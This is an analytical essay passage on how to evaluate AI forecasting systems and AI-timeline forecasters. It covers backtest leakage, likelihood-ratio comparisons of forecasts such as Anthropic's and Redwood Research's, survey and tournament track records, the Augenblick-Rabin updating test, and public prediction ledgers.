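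Hiding past events from a language model is difficult. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the pandemic began. Even if every page was that old, later information had probably influenced which ones the search engine returned. Some search results also carry the wrong date, and a model may have been trained on information about events after its official cutoff.

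The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose a tester in 2025 asks a system to forecast, as if it were 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. The tester can use this question only because she died in 2022. If she were still alive, it would be unresolved, because she would not turn 100 until 2026. A system that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can therefore deduce that the answer is no without knowing anything about her health. An honest forecaster who said 30% in 2021 would get a Brier score of 0.09, while the system can say 0% and get a perfect score of 0.

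A few questions like this can change the result of a close comparison. According to Metaculus, a system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 in a backtest in which the superforecasters' median scored 0.111. If a system that would score 0.111 by forecasting alone can deduce the answers to three typical questions in every hundred, its score becomes 0.111 × 0.97, or 0.108. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, needed no forecasting for this sort of reason.

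This doesn't show that leaks explain AIA Forecaster's result. Its makers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. They also tested it live on 64 markets, but acknowledged that this was too few to distinguish its performance from the market's.

Questions that a program writes from old news stories can also give away their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Hardly anyone would have asked that beforehand. Paleka and colleagues found that even simple programs could get more than 80% of one such set right.

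Finally, a system can find human forecasts of the same event and copy them. For example, people had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win a medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and many had explained their reasoning online. If a system reads this material and then does as well as the crowd, it hasn't shown that it can forecast independently. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every system the crowd's forecast and measuring how much each system improves on it, which is close to what Dominus later did with ForecastBench.

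Paleka and colleagues admit that they can't prove leaks have inflated any published claim. Metaculus says that several bots developed with strict backtests also did well in live contests. FutureSearch checked some of its own backtests for leaks and, in a sample of searches by one leading model, found no terms that became relevant only later. But it says it can't rule out that a more recently trained model has an advantage, because such a model knows the recent news better and can search more precisely.

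### Conditional and long-range questions

Many of the forecasts people would most like to buy are conditional, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on such questions in about 2025 and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. For a later Astral Codex Ten article, Alexander asked the institute's researchers how well AIs were doing in 2026. The researchers thought AIs were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and wouldn't guess whether AIs were better than an average smart person. They expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new test.

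Even a good conditional forecast may not show what causes what. If the Democrats win an election because the economy is already bad, the economy may well be bad the following year, but not because they won. Nobody can rerun the election to check, so the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes. It is unclear whether skill at forecasting the game carries over to real policies.

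There is even less evidence about long-range forecasts. The cup covers about four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions resolved by April 2026 were mostly short-range. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge on forecasts spanning years, though good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously.

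Alexander tried a long-range question himself, asking how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. The estimates were 7% from FutureSearch's system, 8.8% from Preseen's and 5 to 10% from a human superforecaster. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but systems built on similar models and using similar websites could easily make the same mistake.

Alexander then asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with checks on what data centres were doing. FutureSearch gave it 1% and Preseen 2.2%. Alexander, whose allies were putting much of their money and effort into such a treaty, decided that these systems were probably not good at this kind of question. He may be right, but he admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject their forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views.

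A public record of forecasts outside the tournaments is beginning to build up. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives probabilities and reasoning from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, along with experts' forecasts for six of the events. Readers can sort the questions by time horizon and see which have resolved.

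## How to test AI-timeline forecasters before their dates arrive

Readers can partly test a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive before it does, because the forecast also implies something about each year until then. Suppose forecaster A gives a 50% chance that AI will reach an agreed milestone by the end of 2027, and forecaster B gives 10%. If AI reaches it by then, A will have given that outcome five times the probability B did. If it doesn't, the evidence favours B more weakly, by 1.8 to 1, because B gave that outcome 90% and A gave it 50%. A reader who began with even odds on which was the better forecaster would end up 83% confident in A in the first case and 64% confident in B in the second.

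B can build a stronger case by waiting, provided that both forecasters also gave probabilities for later years.

| End of year | A's chance of arrival by then | B's chance of arrival by then | If it hasn't arrived, the evidence favours B by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 10% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 2028 | 60% | 15% | 2.1 to 1 |
| 2030 | 75% | 25% | 3 to 1 |
| 2035 | 90% | 45% | 5.5 to 1 |

Each ratio replaces the one above it, since a milestone that AI hasn't reached by 2030 also wasn't reached by 2027. On these figures, B has to wait until about 2035 for evidence as strong as A could get in 2027. If the milestone arrives late, the comparison depends on how much probability each forecaster gave to the years in which it arrived. A gave 15% to 2029 and 2030 together and B gave 10%, so A would still gain a little on B if the milestone came up to three years after A's median.

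All of these calculations need more than a single date. Two forecasters with a median of 2035 might give 5% and 25% to arrival by 2027, and arrival by then would favour the second by 5 to 1.

### Agreeing on the milestone

The ratios also assume that A and B would agree on whether AI had reached the milestone. Suppose A's 50% and B's 10% were for an AI that can do an AI researcher's whole job, and that A would have given 95% and B 85% for an AI that writes most of a researcher's code. Suppose also that at the end of 2027, AI writes most of the code but can't do the whole job. If A's admirers count this as the arrival he predicted, they will claim evidence of 5 to 1 in his favour. But A had given this in-between outcome 45% and B had given it 75%, so it favours B by about 1.7 to 1.

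Small differences in wording can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and people checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines.

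In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Late that year Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, tried to make this prediction specific enough to be proved false. It inferred from Anthropic's descriptions that powerful AI could do virtually all of three kinds of work: AI research and development, the remote part of scientific research in most fields, and most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, Redwood will consider the prediction false.

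Redwood also had to guess what probability Anthropic meant. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, but Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also used phrases such as "pretty well on track", which might mean only 25%. Redwood settled on about 50% for Anthropic, while its own author gave 6%. With those figures, the result would favour Anthropic by about 8 to 1 if powerful AI arrived on time, and Redwood by 1.9 to 1 if it didn't. If Anthropic meant 25%, those ratios fall to about 4 to 1 and 1.25 to 1, and nobody outside the company can tell which probability it meant.

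Redwood looked for evidence that would arrive before July 2027 and found little. Amodei had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025. Redwood thought this hadn't come true, though it called the situation complicated. It also considered the share of code written by AI a poor measure. Anthropic's employees reported that Claude sped them up by only 20 to 40%, though it was probably writing most of the code they committed.

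Redwood worked backwards from March 2027 and wrote the interim predictions it thought Anthropic ought to accept. It took the schedule of *AI 2027* and shortened it to 60% of its length. On that schedule, Anthropic's research engineers would work 1.8 times as fast as without AI in March 2026, almost three times as fast in June and about five times as fast in September, and by December AI would do virtually all of their work. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, but that doesn't settle whether the engineers sped up as predicted, because engineers can speed up a great deal before a company's research as a whole does.

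Redwood's own expectations have already had one test. Its main argument against early 2027 was that METR's trend pointed to AIs completing three-hour tasks with 80% reliability only at the end of 2026. METR recorded such a result in May, more than seven months ahead of Redwood's projection, though Redwood may still be right about July 2027.

### People who answered the same questions

Having both sides answer the same questions is a much better test than having one side write the other's interim predictions. Several surveys and tournaments now ask both sides the same questions, and their results are the closest the field has to complete records.

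AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a 2025 survey of 421 forecasters and analysed the results with Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project. Most of the forecasters came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Of the forecasters, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. The sample was junior and drawn from people already interested in early dates.

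The table shows how the median forecaster did. The last column covers the roughly one-third of forecasters who also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
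| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publishing, so the 86% may refer to the older figure.)

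The median forecast was very close on two benchmarks and poor on revenue. Part of the revenue miss came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters had extrapolated growth of two or three times a year, and tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19 billion.

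The survey's forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its models' risk ratings. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomy. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median estimates have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time.

These forecasts provide far fewer independent tests than the number of forecasters suggests. All 111 people who gave a range for revenue were forecasting the same number, so when it came in high, many of them were wrong at once. Scores on the five benchmarks also tend to rise together, according to Epoch AI, perhaps because they reflect a single underlying ability. If the correlation between any two results were 0.5, the five would carry about as much information as 1.7 independent questions. Accuracy also depended on when people answered.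 OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through, and the median forecast for FrontierMath went from about 30% too low to about 10% too high.

The Forecasting Research Institute's test covers a longer period. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject specialists from June to October 2022 and rewarded them for accuracy and persuasive arguments. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

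| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio favouring specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU benchmark | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

All four questions depend on how quickly language models improved after 2022, so we can't multiply their ratios as if they were independent, which would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. If we treat them as one question asked four times, the evidence favours the specialists by only about 3 to 1.

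The specialists may have led on AI because they were optimistic about technology in general, rather than because they knew more about AI. Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated green technology, and the specialists overestimated it more. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. General optimism would explain why the specialists did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on hydrogen. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

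Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which favors such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

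The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%, so the result would favour the specialists by 9 to 1 if he has, but would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1 if he hasn't.

Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, along with members of the public. LEAP has an unusually exact definition of AGI: a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The outcome is easy to determine because the panellists will vote on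 whether such a system exists.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming it did happen, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Together, the experts' two answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, which would put their unconditional median in the late 2050s.

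The panel's short-range forecasts were out of date almost immediately. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, METR's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Outsiders could therefore remove much of the uncertainty if they could tell which experts were best, but the panel hasn't existed long enough for them to do so.

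Benjamin Todd, who found that nearly everyone had underestimated recent progress, is on the panel himself and graded his own answers. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026. By Todd's account, it scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also forecast a score of 23% on another test, LiveCodeBench Pro, by the end of 2026, but the score was already 53% a year before then. Results for his other three forecasts stayed within the ranges he had given, though his forecast for AI companies' revenue may turn out too high. The groups he compares himself with mostly did worse. Superforecasters, for instance, expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue to be $90 billion at the end of 2026, and it reached $100 billion by July.

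Todd attributes most of his errors to how he handled the faster AI progress since 2024. He didn't know whether it would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. When almost every surprise is in the same direction, a table of groups ranks them largely by how fast they expected AI to improve, so the most optimistic group will look the most skilful until progress slows.

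### Whether short-range accuracy carries over

Even if a forecaster is clearly good at predicting next year's benchmarks and revenue, should we trust her date for AI that transforms the economy?

Next year's results can probably help test a forecaster's long-range dates, because those dates depend partly on how fast the forecaster thinks AI is improving. In the AI Digest survey, those who expected human-level machines before 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than the other respondents did. If progress had stalled in 2025, they would rightly have lost credibility.

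Short-range forecasting also gives people practice. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reviews psychological research on when experts perform well, and prompt feedback is one of the most important conditions. Someone who predicts the arrival of human-level AI gets no feedback for decades. Armstrong and Sotala recommend breaking the problem up and training on related tasks where feedback is available. Annual benchmark forecasts fit that description quite well.

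So far, though, short-run accuracy has been little help in choosing between long-range forecasts. In the survey, people with dates of 2030 or earlier had an average accuracy score of −0.014 on the benchmarks, and people with later dates had 0.059. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so the gap is tiny, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 39% of the time. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and people's views on the risk of various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero.

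These results don't prove that the two skills are unrelated. Hardly anyone in the survey expected human-level machines after 2040, so it compared early dates with slightly less early ones. Its benchmark questions amounted to perhaps two independent tests. Many of the tournament's 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and a noisy measure of accuracy makes real correlations look weaker. If only 40% of the variation in accuracy scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.19. More basically, neither result measures long-range accuracy, because those outcomes haven't happened yet. The results show only that accurate people don't share a distinctive view of the future, which is still a problem for an outsider who hoped to find the right view by asking who had been accurate.

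Two forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away. They disagree largely about how well a high benchmark score indicates an ability to do real work. Both could forecast every score correctly for years without settling that disagreement. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about dates.

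Revenue is an imperfect test, even though customers pay for work that gets done. A company can earn a great deal from an assistant that makes programmers faster without being close to building one that replaces them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that models become more impressive at the rate that people with early dates predict, but that their usefulness grows at the rate predicted by people with late dates. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him, except that revenue outran the forecasts of people who already expected very rapid progress.

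Older predictions offer little reassurance. Armstrong and Sotala used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, published between the 1950s and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint where the author had given a range. Experts' dates were commonly fifty years apart. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, and so did 13 of the 33 from journalists, writers and other non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed a very similar pattern. (Another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, did poorly. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the author's expected death.)

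That is a reason to distrust anyone who offers a date on authority alone. It is weaker evidence about forecasters today. Armstrong and Sotala compared the groups mostly by looking at graphs, and only predictions with early dates could have failed by 2012. Many of the predictions were based only on the forecasters' feelings. Forecasters in 2026 can be tested on their predictions about benchmarks, revenue and METR's time horizons, and most of those measures didn't exist in 2012.

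Evidence from other subjects is thin. Muehlhauser studied forecasting exercises that looked at least ten years ahead and learned little of value, according to *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a post summarising his study. The forecasts were often too imprecise to judge or hard to check, and forecasters rarely said how confident they were. The original study, at Open Philanthropy, adds that an agency may stop reliably measuring a quantity before the forecast comes due. In AI this can happen within months. The AI Digest survey included a question about OpenAI's rating for persuasion, and OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

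An exception is a set of forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to borders. So expertise can help over such periods, depending on the subject. However, the researchers deliberately chose things that rarely change, and AI changes often.

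A good short-range record suggests that a forecaster knows the field and states sensible probabilities. It is weak evidence about the step from benchmark scores to a transformed economy, where most of the disagreement lies, so better questions would be about that step. Redwood says it would want an early prediction that Anthropic expects to come true and Redwood doesn't, and that would change Redwood's mind if it came true. The benchmark questions usually fail the first condition, and a bet on some company's share price would fail the second.

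Some questions can test a forecaster's timeline before its date arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute designed the panel survey behind *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* around the theory that AI will speed up its own development, one of the main reasons people give for early dates. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people with late dates should reconsider if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or did more than half of AI research. A forecaster can make a question like this much more useful by writing down beforehand how far each answer would move her date, as Christiano did with the Mathematical Olympiad.

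### Whether a forecaster changes her mind too much

Before outcomes are known, outsiders can also examine how a forecaster's probabilities change. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) devised a test for this in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, and it requires no knowledge of the subject being forecast.

Suppose a forecaster now gives an event probability p, and next month she will give it p′. If she is reasonable, p′ must on average equal p. (If she expected to be at 40% next month, she should say 40% now.) Augenblick and Rabin measure how far she moves by the squared change, (p′ − p)², and how uncertain she is by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0 or 100%. Since p′ averages p,

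average of (p′ − p)² = average of p′² − p²

and

p(1 − p) − average of p′(1 − p′) = average of p′² − p².

The two right-hand sides are identical, so on average she should change her mind only as much as she becomes more certain. Adding up the months gives the same result for any longer period.

For example, the chance that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and the movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0 or 100%, for a total movement of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

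Suppose that in January a forecaster gives a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, then changes it to 25% in April, 45% in July and 35% in October. Her total movement is 0.0725, almost six times the 0.0125 drop in her uncertainty, from 0.24 to 0.2275. This doesn't prove that she overreacted, because the two quantities have to match only on average. She was right to change her forecast each time if the news in those months really did point one way and then the other.

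One person's revisions of one forecast will rarely be enough to rule that out. In the 2019 working version, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a reasonable person who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above about 2.07, and they suspect the true limit is nearer 1.31. Someone who swings between 40% and 60% adds 0.04 each time, so she would need 33 swings to pass 1.31, which would take more than eight years at one revision a quarter.

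It's even harder to prove that a forecaster is stubborn. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win unless he commits a gaffe. Each day without one slightly raises his chances, and if he gets through the campaign, an observer's estimate rises from 50% to 100% in steps so small that their squares add up to almost zero. Similarly, a forecaster who lowers her probability of AGI by 2030 a little each quarter, because nothing has happened, may be updating correctly.

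The test becomes useful when it combines many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3. A forecast that starts at 50% and runs until its question resolves should move 0.25 on average, so about a dozen such forecasts are enough, or about 33 if they start at 10%. Timeline forecasters would need more, because one impressive new model can shift all their probabilities on the same day. Between 2011 and 2014, more than three thousand people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. By this test, their forecasts moved 20% too much on average. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others, which suggests a habit.

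Passing the test doesn't make someone a good forecaster. A person who says 50% until the day a question resolves has a movement of 0.25, and her uncertainty falls by 0.25, so she passes perfectly while knowing nothing about the question. The test is also better at catching people who keep returning to 50% than people who drift steadily in one direction, and steady drift is the fault Yudkowsky saw in the Metaculus forecasters.

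The test also doesn't work on a list of median dates like Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. Augenblick and Rabin show that when people report only the value they expect, any sequence of revisions might be reasonable, because large swings are normal if the possible values are far enough apart. Median dates have the same problem. Moving a median from 2028 to 2031 might mean cutting the chance of arrival by 2028 from 50% to 45%, or to 20%. The test needs probabilities for a fixed event by a fixed date, which also rules out forecasts like "AGI within ten years", because the deadline changes with the date of the forecast.

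### What an outsider could ask for

The four demands that Jotto999 made of forecasters apply to timelines too, but a forecaster whose dates are years away has to supply more. An outsider could reasonably request the following:

1. Every dated forecast about AI that she has made since an announced starting day, including any she has since abandoned.
2. Her probability that the milestone will have arrived by each of several years, such as 2027, 2030, 2035 and 2050, and the probability that it never will.
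3. A definition that stays the same as long as the forecast runs. If she thinks of a better one, she can start a second forecast and keep the first going.
4. A judge with no stake in the answer. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The judge also needs instructions for what to do if a benchmark changes or disappears.
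5. An extrapolation of the current trend, recorded on the same day, since individuals in the 2022 tournament couldn't beat one.
6. Answers to the same questions from at least one rival with a very different date.
7. A log of every revision, with the date and the reason, and an entry at regular intervals even when nothing has changed.

Members of LEAP could already supply much of this, because the panel asks people who disagree the same questions with fixed wording. It has also begun repeating questions. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters twice rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

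Two public ledgers of AI predictions meet different criteria on the list. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the coming year and grades them in the next edition. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects other people's predictions.

| Requirement | State of AI Report | AI Forecast Ledger |
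|---|---|---|
| Every forecast | Yes, 78 since 2018 | No, only the "loudest" |
| Probabilities | No | Verdicts ignore them |
| Fixed definitions | Wording never changes | The ledger writes its own grading rules |
| Outside judge | No, the authors grade | Yes, with two AI models as checkers |
| Trend baseline | No | No |
| Rival answers | Readers can vote on open forecasts | No |
| Logged revisions | One-year forecasts, never revised | Logs changes to verdicts |

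The State of AI Report's great strength is that it publishes its misses along with its hits, so readers can calculate a hit rate. Of the 69 predictions it has graded, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses, which gives a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The report grades its own predictions and tells readers to treat the partial grades "with appropriate suspicion". Those grades matter most in the latest batch, which had two hits, three misses and five partial hits. The score for that year ranges from 20% to 70%, depending on how much credit the partial hits get.

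They also argue that a coin toss is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions are of unusual events. They are probably right, but without probabilities or a baseline, nobody can tell whether 48% is impressive. It would be an excellent record if informed readers had given these events a 20% chance on average, but not if they had given them 50%.

Attaching probabilities to several years would also be fairer to the authors. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. If they had given 30% to the first year and 40% to the next three combined, they would have earned partial credit for the prediction without being able to claim they got the timing right.

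AI Forecast Ledger is stronger on evidence. It links each verdict to dated, archived sources, has two AI models judge the prediction without seeing its verdict, and records any changes to its verdicts. As of September 2026 it listed eleven predictions, of which five had settled and one had come true. But we can learn almost nothing about AI forecasters from this 20% hit rate, because the predictions that attract attention tend to be extreme ones, which usually fail, and a person with one entry may have made fifty less prominent forecasts that nobody logged.

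The ledger's single hit, credited to Yudkowsky, is the Mathematical Olympiad gold medal. He had given it only a 16% probability, but because the ledger doesn't account for probabilities, a reader would assume that he expected it.

One of the four misses has a different problem. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The ledger's test is whether demand for radiologists fell, and it cites a 17% rise in their number between 2014 and 2023. Those figures make his advice look bad, but they don't measure how well the software read scans in 2021, which is what he had predicted. The entry's history starts in June 2026, so the rule dates from about five years after the deadline, when the employment outcome was already known.

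The ledger's six open predictions should eventually be better evidence, because they were selected for the ledger and given grading rules in advance. They include the arrival of a superhuman coder and Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is about a decade away. The State of AI Report has nine open predictions for 2027 and could still improve that record by publishing a probability beside each one.
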